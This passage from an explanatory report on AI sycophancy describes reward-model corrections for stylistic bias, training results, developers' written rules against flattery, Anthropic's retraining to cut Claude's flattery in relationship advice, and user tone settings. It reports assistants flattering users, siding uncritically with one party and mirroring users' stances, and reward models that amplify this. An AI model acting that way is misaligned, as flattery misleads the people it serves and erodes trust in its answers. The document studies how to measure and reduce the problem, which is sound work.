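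A crude correction can make a reward model more accurate on some comparisons and less accurate on others. Shinoda and colleagues compared the neuron edit with older methods, including one that estimates how much of a reply's score comes from its length and subtracts that amount. On test pairs where the plainer reply was better, this method raised one reward model's accuracy from 50% to 80%. On pairs where the more elaborate reply was better, accuracy fell from 88% to 60%, and overall accuracy did not change. The neuron edit avoided these large shifts, but it also helped little. On the pairs where the plainer reply was better, one model improved by about two percentage points and the other got slightly worse.

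Liu and colleagues edit only the last step of the reward model, which turns its internal representation of a reply into a score. Their method, BiasReducer, finds the internal direction that corresponds to each of several features, including length, confidence, emoji and sycophancy. It then reduces that direction's weight in the score, while limiting how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary comparisons. For a new set of replies, it selects the features that seem to influence the scores most, without needing data on which replies people preferred.

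Across five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard from 52.5% to 60.8%. On the test built from human votes that conflict with stylistic cues, it raised average accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is a large gain but still only about chance.

The more relevant result comes from training chat models on the edited rewards. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies.

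| Chat model | Measure | Before training | Original reward | Edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | Quality (1–10) | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Quality (1–10) | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

The original reward made both models more sycophantic, as the theory of amplification predicts, and the edited reward made them less sycophantic than they were at the start. Quality did not drop noticeably. But the sycophancy scores were low throughout, so the test provides little evidence about seriously sycophantic assistants. The edits also changed several features together, so the improvement may not have come from changing the sycophancy feature.

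Most of these edits would not reduce style mirroring. A penalty on emoji, for example, is the same whether or not the user's message contains any, so a preference for matching the user would remain. To remove that preference, an edit has to target a relation between the message and the reply, such as agreement or repeated wording.

### Written rules and targeted retraining

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI says it wants the default style to be warm, empathetic and helpful, but adaptable. On flattery, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes a 2025 version of the Model Spec, which says the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" and not give empty praise. An October 2025 revision, summarised in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), covers users who express distress or beliefs with no basis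 in reality. It distinguishes sympathy from mirroring by recommending "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas".

Anthropic sets out its rules in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses in training. Askell told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that it is fine for Claude to say things that are hard to hear, as long as it isn't harsh. Anthropic also asks for a model that is "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" in another text on Claude's character, which wphillipmoore (2026) quotes.

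The two companies want much the same behaviour, a kind manner with independent content, but Anthropic's text gives more weight to honesty. It treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone as a violation. This rule covers replies that the agreement penalty would miss. An assistant that says "there are many views on this" to a user who is plainly wrong has not agreed, so an agreement detector would not flag the reply.

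A written rule against sycophancy doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents the document as a target for its models, not a description of how they already behave. The company has since published tests for compliance, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

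Anthropic has reported the results of measuring sycophancy and then training against it. In conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% overall, according to company figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, subjects where users care about the answer and nobody can easily check it.

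*Anthropic Reduces Claude's Flattery in Relationship Advice* (ypyl, 2026) reports that Claude's flattery included siding uncritically with one person in a dispute and reading romantic interest into friendly behaviour. Anthropic retrained Claude on dialogues aimed at these patterns, using its constitution as the standard for evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 showed flattery in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6.

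This is the most encouraging evidence that developers can reduce stance mirroring in a commercial assistant. But successive models differ in many ways, so the targeted training may not explain the whole reduction. The classifier also measured willingness to push back, so a model could score better by disagreeing more with everyone, including people who are right. A fair test would include disputes told from both sides and users whose opinions are correct.

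### Settings that users can see

Developers can let users make some of these choices. In January 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT users could select a base style and tone and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. The same update also made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality better at adapting its tone to the context.

For style, visible settings have clear advantages. Users know why the assistant sounds as it does and can change the style back. The assistant also doesn't have to guess who the user is, and the experiments with dialects suggest that a wrong guess can be insulting. A stable setting might also avoid the problem with Brandt and Wang's chatbot, if people did dislike it because it changed its style every turn.

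Settings are also clumsy, because someone who enjoys emoji while planning a party may not want them in an answer about a biopsy, and many people will never open the menu. A Portuguese speaker shouldn't have to choose Portuguese from a list before getting a useful answer. Automatic adaptation is reasonable when the assistant could give the user an acceptable reason for it. "I'm avoiding technical terms because you said you were new to this" passes that test, but "I'm telling you the mole is harmless because you seem to hope so" fails it.

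A user who chooses a warmer tone setting might also get more agreement, because researchers have linked some of the internal representations behind warm replies to sycophancy. Developers could check for this by running the 12 versions of the mole question under every setting to see whether the advice stays the same, as it should. Fixed settings would make such tests easier, because any remaining shift in tone between casual and formal messages would be one the user did not request.

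Users should have only partial control over an assistant's emotional tone. People can reasonably choose in advance between a warm assistant and a brisk one. But somebody in a rage may want an ally at that moment and regret it the next day, so by default the assistant should acknowledge the anger without joining in.

A user setting would be a poor way to control mirroring of stance, even if users liked it. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* cites a 2026 study in Science in which participants trusted sycophantic replies more and said they were more likely to return for similar questions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disliked extra agreement, but it still left their decisions closer to their first leaning. A user who switched on an "agreeable" mode could not tell which answers it had changed unless they already knew the right ones.

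Users can still openly ask for one side of an argument, for example to prepare for a debate. The assistant can then make the strongest case for that side and say that it has left out the other.
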